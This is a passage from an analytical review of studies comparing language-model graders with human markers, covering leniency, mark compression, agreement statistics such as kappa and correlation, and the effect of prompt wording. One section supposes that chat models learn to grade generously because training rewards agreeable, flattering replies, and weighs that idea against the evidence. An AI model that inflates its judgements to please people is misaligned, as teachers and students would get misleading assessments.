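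In other studies, some models are generous. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) analysed 3,041 answers by computer science students at a Spanish university. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10, and three models graded it too, using the question and an ideal answer.

| Model | Bias | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-flash | +1.28 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
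| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.55 | 1.39 | 0.81 |

The instructor, the answers and the instructions were the same for all three models, so the differences in bias come from the models. Qwen was more generous than the instructor, and DeepSeek was stricter. Gemini's average was almost the same as the instructor's, but its typical error was 1.22 points.

In *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025), German schoolteachers were stricter than most of the models. The 37 teachers rated 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. Their overall ratings averaged 3.65. Mixtral (4.60), o1-preview (4.41) and GPT-4o (4.34) averaged significantly higher, while GPT-3.5 (3.85) and LLaMA 3 (3.55) did not differ significantly from the teachers. About five teachers rated each story, so one harsh teacher can't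 explain the gap. Newer models have since replaced all five models in the study.

Although o1-preview was lenient, its ranking of the essays matched the teachers' more closely than any other model's did, with a correlation of 0.74. LLaMA 3's ranking had almost no relation to the teachers' (0.09), and its repeated scores for the same essay barely agreed. It would still look like the best match if judged on generosity alone, because its average score was closest to theirs.

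Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, also found that models usually marked higher than people. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university, each already marked by one academic, and tried four ways of prompting each model. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. The model's average was higher than the academics' in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting method, by up to 7.3 marks, and six of those differences were statistically significant. The exception was GPT-5.1 given only the essay and the rubric, which averaged 3.6 marks lower than the academics.

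The largest comparison of models points the other way. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. Each answer earned 1 point if correct, 0.5 if almost correct and 0 if incorrect. The teachers' average was 0.726, higher than that of any model. The models ranged from 0.290 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.608 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Jukiewicz describes GPT-5 and the Gemini models as giving mostly high grades, but the published counts show that GPT-5 and all but one of the Gemini models gave 0 more often than 1.)

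In Jukiewicz's data, the more generous a model was, the better it usually agreed with the teachers, who were themselves generous. The study measured agreement with a form of the intraclass correlation that falls when two graders' averages differ, unlike the form used in Kim and colleagues' study of two instructors. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most generous model, agreed best with the teachers (0.47), and GPT-4.1 nano, the strictest, agreed worst (0.20). Across all 18 models, the published averages and agreement figures correlate at 0.89. One exception is GPT-4o mini, which was slightly more generous than GPT-4o but agreed less well with the teachers, perhaps because it gave half the answers the middle grade.

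This isn't the same as models preferring generous teachers, because every model graded lower on average than the teachers did. A stricter teacher who ranked the answers the same way would have matched most of the models better. The published prompt may also have made the models stricter. It names the three grades but leaves out the longer descriptions, under which a student who understood only "some aspects of the task" could still earn half a point. A model that took "almost correct" literally would have given many of those students no points.

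Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, found a similar gap on mock essay questions for the final level of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, a qualification for investment professionals. A certified grader and GPT-4.1 graded the same 989 answers, and the human scores averaged 5.6 points higher out of 100. But the prompt told GPT-4.1 to be strict and follow the grading details exactly, so the gap may reflect the instructions more than the model. Shetty and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that the reference answers were shorter than the answers being graded, which could also have lowered GPT-4.1's scores.

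Twenty-three language models, rather than candidates, wrote those 989 answers, so we can check whether GPT-4.1 favoured its own work. It graded its own answers more harshly than the human grader did, giving them 54.4 against the human's 68.5, the largest gap for any of the 23 models. But in the surgery pilot, five of the six models had tended to grade their own answers higher than the other models did.

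### What changes the direction

Whether a model is lenient or strict in one study doesn't reliably predict how it will grade in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was almost exactly as lenient as the Spanish instructor, but on Jukiewicz's programming tasks it gave an average score of 0.368, about half the teachers' average. OpenAI's o1 was among the harsh raters in Jiao and colleagues' study of essays by learners of Chinese, while its preview version was one of the most lenient on the German stories. The human graders also differed between studies, so these contrasts don't show how much the models themselves changed.

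Differences within a single study are easier to interpret. Zhao and colleagues divided the Spanish questions into six topics. DeepSeek was 1.16 points too strict on software architecture but 0.32 too lenient on Spring Boot, a tool for building web applications. Qwen was 1.28 points too lenient overall and 2.27 too lenient on Spring Boot. An instructor who measured either model's bias on one topic and applied the same correction to another could easily make the grades worse.

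A model can also be more generous than human graders on one criterion and harsher on another in the same rubric. In the German study, o1-preview gave plot logic 5.19 where the teachers gave 3.93, but it gave spelling and punctuation 2.91 where they gave 3.43, although the second difference was not statistically significant. In the bioscience study, GPT-4o's marks were up to 16.1 higher than the academics' for content and, under a different prompting condition, up to 8 lower for presentation. Such differences can offset each other, so an overall mark can look about right.

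In the bioscience study, when GPT-5.1 had only the rubric to guide it, marking the essays one after another in the same chat raised its average from 3.6 marks below the academics' to 7.3 above. GPT-4o's average also rose, from 1.2 to 7.1 marks above. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models' marks drifted upwards as they marked more essays, but they did not analyse the order of the marks, so the cause is unknown. Showing the models some human marks, with or without written feedback, left their averages above the academics'.

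Compared with human markers, the models tend to mark weaker work up and stronger work down. Kay and colleagues estimate that an essay the academics marked at 50 would get about 16 marks more from the models, and one they marked at 80 about 13 fewer. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which covers the same three universities as Corsi and colleagues' study, found the same tendency in Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, these models agreed with the human markers on work worth somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

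A model's average generosity therefore depends partly on the class. Suppose a model's mark is always 30 plus half the human mark, so that the two agree at 60. In a class where the human marks average 55, the model averages 57.5 and looks generous. In a class averaging 68, as in the Cambridge sample, the same model averages 64 and looks strict. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because some essays with very low human marks happened to get a harsh marker, but the effect on a class average would look the same.

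Question difficulty can produce a similar effect even in an unbiased model. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether answers in a bioinformatics course met a rubric's criteria. The models were less accurate on harder questions. Teaching assistants' marks averaged 96 per cent on the easiest group of questions and 40 per cent on the group labelled hard.

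If a question has one criterion and 96 of 100 students meet it, a model that misjudges one answer in ten at random will wrongly fail about 9.6 students and wrongly pass about 0.4, lowering the class average by about 9 percentage points. If only 40 students meet the criterion, the same model will wrongly fail about 4 and wrongly pass about 6, raising the average by about 2 points. Random mistakes therefore make a model look strict on easy questions and slightly lenient on hard ones.

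Random mistakes only partly explain why the teachers were more generous than all 18 models on the programming tasks. The teachers gave full marks to 63 per cent of the answers, which left more room for mistakes to lower grades than to raise them. But mistakes that were equally likely in either direction would pull the average towards 0.5, not below it. Since 14 of the 18 models averaged less than 0.5, those 14 really were stricter than the teachers.

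### Why might some models mark high?

One common suggestion is that models learn to be agreeable. After learning from large amounts of text, chat models go through further training that rewards replies people rate highly. If people prefer kind and encouraging replies, the model may learn to grade students' work generously too. Seßler and colleagues similarly suggest that models can pick up biases in training that make their ratings milder, but their study did not test this.

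There is better evidence that models write agreeable comments. Zhao and colleagues found praise in 78 to 87 per cent of the models' comments, compared with 64 per cent of the instructor's. For answers that the instructor graded from 0 to 2, the models included praise about half the time, while the instructor did so less than a quarter of the time. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified praise by searching for certain words.

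But agreeable comments did not always come with high marks. DeepSeek marked more strictly than the instructor but praised students in 84 per cent of its comments, almost as often as the lenient Qwen (87 per cent). Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that essays a model praised more also tended to get higher scores from it. Both findings can be true, because a model can praise good essays more than bad ones and still give both low scores.

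Another weakness of the agreeableness theory is that the person giving the instructions is usually a teacher, not the student. A model that has learned to please its user might mark strictly for an examiner who asks for strictness, as GPT-4.1 did on the CFA questions. Newer models also aren't consistently more lenient or stricter than older ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview were more lenient than GPT-3.5 on the German essays, but GPT-5 was stricter than GPT-4o on the programming tasks, and the updates that Sunkavalli tested increased severity in some cases and reduced it in others. Training probably affects generosity, but a general pressure towards kindness can't explain all these results.

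Models may also give too much credit for fluent prose. OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or linked their ideas more explicitly. These features had almost no relation to the human marks. The effects were mostly small, and OpRaise didn't test versions of the essays that differed only in style, so the models could have been rewarding something else that tends to accompany these features. The results are still reasonable evidence that some models reward polished writing more than university markers do.

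A model that gives weight to surface language favors fluent students but may mark down those who make many small mistakes, so its overall generosity depends on the writers. Mathew and colleagues compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters on American school essays and on university essays by learners of English. The models tended to overrate short, thin essays that answered the question, and to underrate well-developed essays with minor language errors. An automatic checker found at least one language error in every essay with the top human score, so human raters evidently tolerated some mistakes. Models could therefore be lenient with polished university work and strict with schoolchildren's essays.

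This would fit Sunkavalli's English results, but the German study is harder to reconcile with it. In that study, GPT-4o and o1-preview rated schoolchildren's stories higher overall than the teachers did, mainly because they were generous about content such as the introduction and the plot. Perhaps readable prose made the content seem better than it was, but Seßler and colleagues did not test that. The models may instead have missed weaknesses in the stories.

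The third possible cause is that the models miss mistakes, and the Spanish data provide some evidence for it. On answers graded from 0 to 2, the instructor pointed out a misconception in 31.5 per cent of comments, while the models did so in only 5 to 7 per cent. A model that misses a misunderstanding may give a wrong answer credit for mentioning the right topic. GPT-4 may have done this with the long, largely incorrect astronomy answer that the students' peers also marked too high.

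However, all three models rarely pointed out misconceptions, and only one of them was clearly lenient. They differed more in how often they mentioned missing content:

| Grader | Average grade compared with the instructor's | Comments that mention missing content |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | 88.5% |
| Instructor | 0 | 77.7% |
| Gemini | +0.06 | 63.1% |
| Qwen | +1.28 | 60.3% |

The stricter the grader, the more often its comments mentioned something missing. With only four graders, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests how DeepSeek could overlook misunderstandings and still give low marks. If a model mainly checks an answer against the ideal one, its strictness will depend on how much it deducts for omissions.

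Models can also find mistakes that aren't there, which makes them stricter. Jukiewicz's review of earlier research cites a study in which models "corrected" code that was already right, and another in which GPT-4 caught almost every error but also raised false alarms. Overlooked errors raise marks and false alarms lower them, so a model's average generosity depends partly on which are more common. Programming may encourage false alarms because a model can always suggest a change to working code, though this is a guess.

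The last explanation is that models copy the grades in their training text. If most of the British essay marks in that text were in the 60s, a model might start from about there and adjust too little for the particular essay. The averages in the bioscience study, from about 62 to 73, are consistent with this, and so is OpRaise's finding that models and humans agreed on work worth around 60. But a model that tended to avoid extreme marks would produce much the same results. Some prompts in Corsi and colleagues' study also gave the distribution of earlier work across the degree classes, so a model could have learned the usual marks from the prompt instead of its training text.

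A model may also lack a good standard for judging a particular group of students. Seßler and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little similar material to learn what German schools expect of a story's content. A model without a good standard for 13-year-olds could grade them too harshly or too generously, depending on whom it compares them with. Mathew and colleagues told models which school grade the writers were in, which sometimes improved agreement with the human scores a little, but not consistently across models or essay collections.

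To test the idea about familiar grades, researchers could have a model mark the same essays on a British percentage scale and on an unfamiliar scale, with equivalent descriptions of each level. If the model is generous only on the familiar scale, the usual grades on that scale are a likely cause. If it is equally generous on both, the cause is more likely to be how it judges the work.

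## How far does the spread of grades explain the agreement?

A model's agreement with a grader depends on the spread of the grader's marks as well as their average. Generous grading can therefore raise measured agreement even when the grader and the model do not tend to give their higher marks to the same work. This can happen when a model avoids extreme marks, when many answers get top marks, or when researchers pool marks from different tests or courses.

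### Models avoid extreme marks

Models can compress their marks into a narrower range than human graders use, as they did with the bioscience essays. Suppose a model's marks follow this rule:

$$\text{model mark} = 61 + 0.3 \times (\text{human mark} - 61).$$

The model gives the same mark as the human at 61, and when the human marks two essays ten marks apart, the model marks them three apart. The gap between the model's mark and the human's is therefore 0.7 times the distance of the human mark from 61. In a class where the human marks are 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66, the average gap is 1.8 marks. In a class where they are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, it is 8.5. The model follows the same rule in both classes, but a study of the first would make it look nearly five times as accurate.

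Suppose two other people mark the essays in the first class, one giving every essay ten marks less than the first grader did and the other giving ten marks more. The essays haven't changed, so the model's marks stay between 60.1 and 62.5.

| Grader | Marks | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten marks stricter | 48 to 56 | 9.3 |
| Original grader | 58 to 66 | 1.8 |
| Ten marks more generous | 68 to 76 | 10.7 |

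Moving from the strictest grader to the original one cuts the error by four-fifths, but making the grader another ten marks more generous raises the error above the strictest grader's. Generosity reduces the error only if it moves the grader's marks towards the centre of the model's marks. If that centre is about 60, a generous grader will agree more closely with the model in a department where marks average 50, but less closely in one where they average 65.

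Compression is common. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) had 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97 per cent of the models' scores, compared with 85 per cent of the human scores. Essays with a human score of 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and those with a human score of 1 averaged 2.15. Compression can occur even when average bias is close to zero. Kimi-K2.6's scores averaged only 0.01 points below the human ones, yet they were compressed like the other models' scores.

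When most human scores are near the middle, a grader that always gives a middle score can seem accurate. The 18 models matched the human score exactly on 36 to 49 per cent of the essays and came within one point on 82 to 95 per cent. The published distribution of human scores implies that a grader that gave every essay a 3 would have matched 37 per cent exactly and come within one point on 85 per cent. That grader would have a QWK of 0, while the models ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, so they had some ability to tell essays apart. Newer proprietary models may be better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, about the level of agreement between human raters, but it scored only 50 essays and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

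Essay length seems to explain part of the compression. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower. This is a fault in the models if the longer essays really were better, but the human raters may have given too much credit for length.

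Other researchers have found the same pattern. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 48 sample essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The human scores covered the full range, while those from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, stayed close to the middle. *MADRAG* (2026) looked separately at school essays that at least one human rater had given the top or bottom score. On these essays, simple prompting produced average errors above 1.5 points. Adding marked examples and a debate between several copies of the model reduced the average error to about 1.0.

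Gemma 3 12B reached a QWK of 0.68 on the GRE essays with a single prompt, higher than any of the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested on school essays. Gemma is unlikely to be the better grader. A more plausible explanation is that the GRE essays are a testing company's samples, which illustrate very different levels of writing, and large differences are easier to rank.

### How much of this is just noise?

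Part of the pattern would appear between any two imperfect graders, because very low marks are partly bad luck. If two graders spread their marks equally and correlate at 0.6, a ten-mark difference in the first grader's marks corresponds on average to a six-mark difference in the second's, even though neither is compressing the marks.

A cleaner test compares the spreads directly. In a Bland–Altman analysis, researchers plot the gap between two graders' marks against the average of the two, rather than against the human mark alone. If $m$ is the model's mark and $h$ the human's, then

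$$\operatorname{cov}\left(m-h,\ \frac{m+h}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma_m^2-\sigma_h^2}{2}.$$

The left side is zero when the spreads are equal, however noisy the graders are. A consistent downward slope in the plot therefore means the model uses a narrower range.

*Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) used this method and regression on 186 essays from an introductory psychology course. Eight instructors and two versions of ChatGPT graded the essays with a detailed rubric. GPT-3.5 gave higher marks than the instructors on average, while GPT-4o's average was closer to theirs. Both versions were more lenient than the instructors with weak essays and stricter with strong ones. Compared with an instructor who rarely gave low marks, they would not have been more lenient with weak essays, but they would have been even stricter with strong ones.

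*Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* (Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues, 2025) found that three ChatGPT models broadly agreed with a human grader on better answers but gave weaker ones higher marks than the human did. The human's lowest mark was 45, while no model went below 60. If this one-sided pattern were typical, models would agree best with people who gave mostly high marks. But the study used only eight answers, all written by ChatGPT, and one human grader.

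### When most answers get full marks

Many quizzes and short assignments have a ceiling that a large share of students reach. As in the surgery pilot, this makes chance matches more likely with a generous grader. Suppose a model and a generous grader each give full marks to 80 per cent of answers, while a strict grader gives them to 40 per cent. Let two graders agree on an answer if both give it full marks or both take something off. If they decide independently, the model and the generous grader will agree on

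$$0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 68\%$$

of the answers, and the model and the strict grader on

$$0.8\times0.4 + 0.2\times0.6 = 44\%.$$

The highest possible agreement also differs, at 100 per cent with the generous grader and 60 per cent with the strict one, because at least 40 per cent of the answers get full marks from the model but not from the strict grader.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for this cap. It divides the agreement above chance by what perfect agreement would score above chance, so with the strict grader it cannot exceed (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Now suppose the model marks down only half of the answers that the generous grader marks down, and an equal number of others. They agree on 80 per cent of answers, and kappa is 0.38, which is higher than the model could reach with the strict grader even at best.

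Ceilings can also make kappa misleadingly low. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns legal summaries rather than student work, two sets of ratings for the form of the summaries matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about 81 per cent, slightly more than the actual agreement. A model could therefore appear to agree very well or very badly with a generous instructor, depending on whether the researcher reports percentage agreement or kappa.

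Correlation has a related problem, because it can be low when an instructor's grades barely vary, even if the model's marks are close to them. Suppose one instructor marks ten answers out of 5 and gives nine 5s and one 4. A model does the same but gives its 4 to a different answer. It matches the instructor on eight answers and misses the other two by one mark, yet the correlation is −0.11. A second instructor gives each mark from 1 to 5 to two answers. In each pair, the model matches the instructor on one answer and misses the other by one mark, going too low on the pair marked 5 and too high on the rest. It matches this instructor on only five answers, but the correlation is 0.89.

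| Measure | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 50% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | −0.11 | 0.86 |

The model looks better in the first class by exact agreement and average error, although it missed the one weaker answer. In the second class, it ranks the answers fairly well.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) reports results close to those of the first class. The researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions and reworded each one in three ways. The human scores ranged only from 7 to 10. Both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the maths answers, and their correlations with the human maths scores were 0.00 and −0.04. Across all subjects, though, each model's average error was less than one point out of ten.

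When human marks are bunched near the maximum, agreement rises only if the model's marks are bunched there too. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025), GPT-4o graded 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course and gave full marks less often than the human graders did. Its marks averaged 1.34 points lower out of 10, and kappa was −0.08. Marks from more generous human graders would have been even further from GPT-4o's.

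### Pooling different quizzes and courses

Researchers often combine scores from several tests before calculating a correlation, which can make a model look much better at ranking students than it is. *LLM-as-a-Grader* (Byun, Rajwal and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two teaching assistants on five quizzes in a university computational linguistics course. About 50 students took each quiz, and the teaching assistants divided the marking between them. Every question was worth 0.2 points, but the quizzes had between 10 and 16 questions, so their maximum scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 points.

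| Quiz | Assistants' average | GPT-4o's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text processing | 1.93 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| Language models | 2.18 | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| Vector space models | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| Distributional semantics | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| Contextual encoding | 2.70 | 2.69 | 0.92 |
| All quizzes pooled | 2.31 | 2.26 | 0.98 |

The pooled correlation is higher than the correlation for any single quiz. This is possible because both the model and the assistants gave more points on quizzes where more points were available.

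If GPT-4o and the assistants spread their scores equally within each quiz, the published statistics imply that about 85 per cent of the variation in the assistants' pooled scores comes from differences between quizzes rather than between students. The same calculation reproduces the pooled correlation of 0.98. A model that gave every student the assistants' average for that quiz, without reading any answers, would have had a pooled correlation of about 0.92. GPT-4o did rank students well on four of the five quizzes, where the correlations within each quiz are high, but the pooled correlation adds very little to that evidence.

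The course also had a generous grading policy. An answer with one or two of the key ideas earned full points even if it left out details, and GPT-4o's prompt included the same rule. Scores were therefore high. The last quiz had 14 questions, so the assistants' average of 2.70 was about 97 per cent of the maximum.

GPT-4o still gave a lower score than the assistants in 38.8 per cent of the 258 cases, the same score in 55 per cent and a higher one in 6.2 per cent. The average difference was only about a quarter of the value of one question, but it shows that a model can be stricter than people who follow the same lenient rule.

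Pooling can also raise the correlation by mixing instructors of different generosity. Suppose one instructor's marks average 80 and another's average 60, both with a standard deviation of 5. A model is given each instructor's usual average and spread but assigns marks at random within each class. Its correlation with either instructor is 0. When the two classes are pooled, the correlation is 0.8, because most of the variation now comes from the difference between the instructors, which the model reproduces. The model would seem to agree well with both instructors, even though its marks reflect only how generous each one is.

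### Three models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues provide the best real test of how much the spread of grades matters, because they used the same models on psychology assignments from three universities. They used 153 of the 761 assignments to choose a prompt for each model, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the other 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to models that had been more accurate on the 153 assignments.

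All three models compressed their marks. A ten-mark difference between two assignments in the human marks corresponded to an average difference of 2.5 marks for GPT, 2.7 for Gemini and 3.0 for Claude. The standard deviation of each model's marks was between 46 and 83 per cent of the human one, depending on the model and the university. The errors by grade show what this means for students:

| Human mark | Average model mark minus human mark |
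|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The human mark alone explained 62 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' errors. Noise would produce some of this. If two graders spread their marks equally and correlate at $r$, one grader's marks explain $(1-r)/2$ of the variation in the differences between them. That is about 27 per cent at a correlation of 0.47, the lowest between human markers in the older studies of degree marking. The rest mostly reflects the models' narrower range.

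The models also tended to be wrong together. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of the assignments, compared with 19 per cent if their errors had been independent, so combining them did little good. These are the results for the weighted average:

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human mark, full sample | 68.0 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
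| Mean absolute error | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Root mean squared error | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Same degree class | 63% | 53% | 35% |

(Root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared gap, so it gives large errors more weight.)

Cambridge had the highest marks and, by most measures, the best agreement, which seems to support the hypothesis. But the models agreed with the human markers at around 60, and Cambridge's average is further from 60 than the other two, so if compression were the only factor, Cambridge's high marks would lower its agreement.

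The models avoided much of that disadvantage because they gave Cambridge work an average mark of about 65, compared with about 60 for work from elsewhere. The Cambridge work may have been better, or the models may have relied on the usual share of each degree class, which the chosen prompts included.

A grader who gave every assignment its university's average mark would have a root mean squared error equal to the standard deviation of the human marks. The combined models' error was lower than this by 1.7 marks at Cambridge, 0.7 at Manchester Metropolitan and only 0.3 at Nottingham. On their own, Claude and GPT each had an error of 7.6 at Nottingham, worse than giving everybody the average. A mean absolute error of 5.2 therefore reflects real skill at Cambridge but hardly any at Nottingham.

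### How much does the mix of grades explain?

In a May 2026 University of Cambridge news article, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suggested that accuracy differed because of the range of grades, which the article describes as narrowest at Cambridge. In Corsi and colleagues' later figures, however, Nottingham's marks had the smallest standard deviation and were also centred closer to the point where models and humans agree. If the mix of grades were the main explanation, Nottingham should have had the best agreement.

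The range explanation is even less convincing for correlation, because a wider range normally makes it higher. Suppose the models' marks followed the human ones everywhere as they did at Cambridge, with the same slope and the same scatter around it. If $r$ is the correlation at Cambridge and $u$ is another university's standard deviation divided by Cambridge's, the expected correlation there is

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

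If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, this predicts about 0.58 for Nottingham, where the actual figure was 0.48, and about 0.75 for Manchester Metropolitan, where it was 0.39. Nottingham's narrow range of grades could therefore account for about half of its shortfall compared with Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan's wide range should have raised its correlation, so its shortfall must have another cause.

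Corsi and colleagues tested the explanation for average error with a Kitagawa decomposition. Demographers use this method to ask, for example, whether one country has a higher death rate because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. Corsi and colleagues used it to ask whether Manchester Metropolitan had larger errors because more of its assignments had marks that the models handle badly, or because the models were less accurate on its assignments than on others with the same marks.

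For a simple version, we can split the assignments into those with human marks in the 60s and all the others. The last row follows from the published figures.

| | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assignments in the 60s | 53% | 36% |
| Average error in the 60s | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Average error elsewhere | 8.4 | 9.9 |

Grade mix accounts for 0.9 marks, or 29 per cent, of the total difference of 3.1 marks between the two universities, and accuracy accounts for the other 2.2. Averaged across the universities, the error is 3.9 marks in the 60s and 9.1 elsewhere, a gap of 5.2. With the errors held at those averages, moving 17 per cent of the assignments out of the 60s adds 0.17 × 5.2, or 0.9 marks. With the share of assignments in each group held at its average instead, the extra error of 3.0 marks in the 60s and 1.6 elsewhere adds about 2.2 marks.

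Two groups are too crude, because "elsewhere" combines marks in the 50s, where the models do fairly well, with the extremes. Corsi and colleagues used four groups (below 50, 50s, 60s, and 70 or above). Grade mix explained 0.4 marks, or 12 per cent of the difference, and accuracy within the groups explained the other 88 per cent. With groups five marks wide, grade mix explained 15 per cent.

Nottingham's average error was about the same as Cambridge's only because two differences roughly cancelled out. Its mix of grades lowered the error by 0.72 marks, as expected from compression, while lower accuracy within the same grades raised it by 0.78 marks.

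### What could the other 88 per cent be?

Random variation in the models' marks doesn't explain the difference in agreement between universities, because the results were nearly identical when each model marked 165 assignments five times. The set of permitted marks doesn't explain it either. All three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68 in the 60s, and in that range the models' error was still more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan as at Cambridge. The choice of prompts should, if anything, have favoured Manchester Metropolitan, which supplied 92 of the 153 assignments used to choose them.

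The type of assignment is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined models marked research reports 6.0 marks too low on average, compared with 1.4 for coursework essays. But the average size of the errors ranged only from 7.7 to 9.1 marks across assignment types, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The difference between examinations and coursework could still affect agreement. According to the university's article, the Cambridge students wrote their examination answers under supervision. Students have time to polish coursework, and some may have used AI to help, which could make good and bad work look more alike to a model that gives weight to style. This is a guess, since no university in the study supplied enough of both kinds of work to check it.

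Inconsistent human marking is another possible explanation. If some markers at Manchester Metropolitan were strict and others generous, assignments of equal quality would get different marks, and no model could match them all. To explain the whole difference in root mean squared error from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan's marks would need additional random variation with a standard deviation of about 7.5 marks. That would be about 45 per cent of all the variation in its marks, and would limit the correlation between two of its markers to about 0.55. A correlation that low is possible, though near the bottom of the range in the older studies.

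The three models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Inconsistent human marking could explain this, but so could a mistake shared by the models. Each assignment had a single moderated mark, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

The universities may also have different standards. The decomposition groups assignments by the mark they received, not by their quality. If Cambridge markers were more generous, a 65 there would reflect weaker work than a 65 at Manchester Metropolitan, but the method would treat the two as equivalent. Differences in generosity could therefore contribute to either part of the result, and the 12 per cent estimates the effect of the grade mix, not of leniency.

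## How far does the prompt decide whom the model resembles?

Changing a sentence or two of a prompt can move a model's average mark from below the midpoint between two human graders to above it. By the midpoint rule, this can change which grader the model matches better. Prompt wording has much less effect on how the stronger models rank students, so it can more easily explain why a model is about as generous as a grader than why the two rank students similarly.

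### One harsh instruction, two exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of grader to be. They used two practical exams from one university. The computer vision exam was worth 35 points and had 570 students, and the machine learning exam was worth about 65 points and had 1,038. Two people graded each student's work independently, and their average mark was the reference grade. Their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points on the vision exam and 5.13 on the machine learning exam.

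The researchers ran 17 open-weight models and several closed ones, which are available only as a service. Each prompt included the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the points available for each part. In the neutral version, the researchers told the model it was "a strict but fair teaching assistant". In the harsh version, they called it a "HARSH" one, told it to give "the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The models could not run the students' code or see its output, so they had to guess from the text whether it would run.

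Habibullah and colleagues treat a model as outside the usable range if its average error is at least about three times the average difference between the human graders. On the vision exam, that limit is 8 points. All 17 open models were below the limit under the neutral prompt, but 14 were outside the usable range under the harsh one, with errors 1.7 to 7.1 times as large as before. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost everyone zero. Being larger did not help much, since GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an average error of 21 points.

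Some models gave zeros that contradicted their own comments. Both human graders gave one student's answer to the first question 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave it 0, although its comment listed parts worth 10 points in total. Of this model's 437 zeros on that question, 86 had comments awarding partial credit. So a sensible comment does not show that the model used it to set the mark.

### Which words did the damage?

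The harsh prompt changed both the tone and the marking policy, so the researchers tested these separately. First they kept the two sentences about withholding credit and changed only the adjective, calling the assistant strict, rigorous or fair. Across five models, the adjective changed the average error by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, and no adjective was consistently worse. Mistral still had an average error of 25 points when the prompt called it a "FAIR" assistant.

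Then they kept the word "HARSH" and added the two sentences one at a time. These are the average errors on the vision exam:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| "HARSH" only | 9.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| "HARSH" and minimum score | 15.6 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| "HARSH" and no partial credit | 12.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| "HARSH" and both sentences | 20.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

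A grader who gave everybody zero would have an error of 26.0. The word "HARSH" alone added less than 2 points to each model's error, and the two sentences added the rest. Which sentence added more depended on the model.

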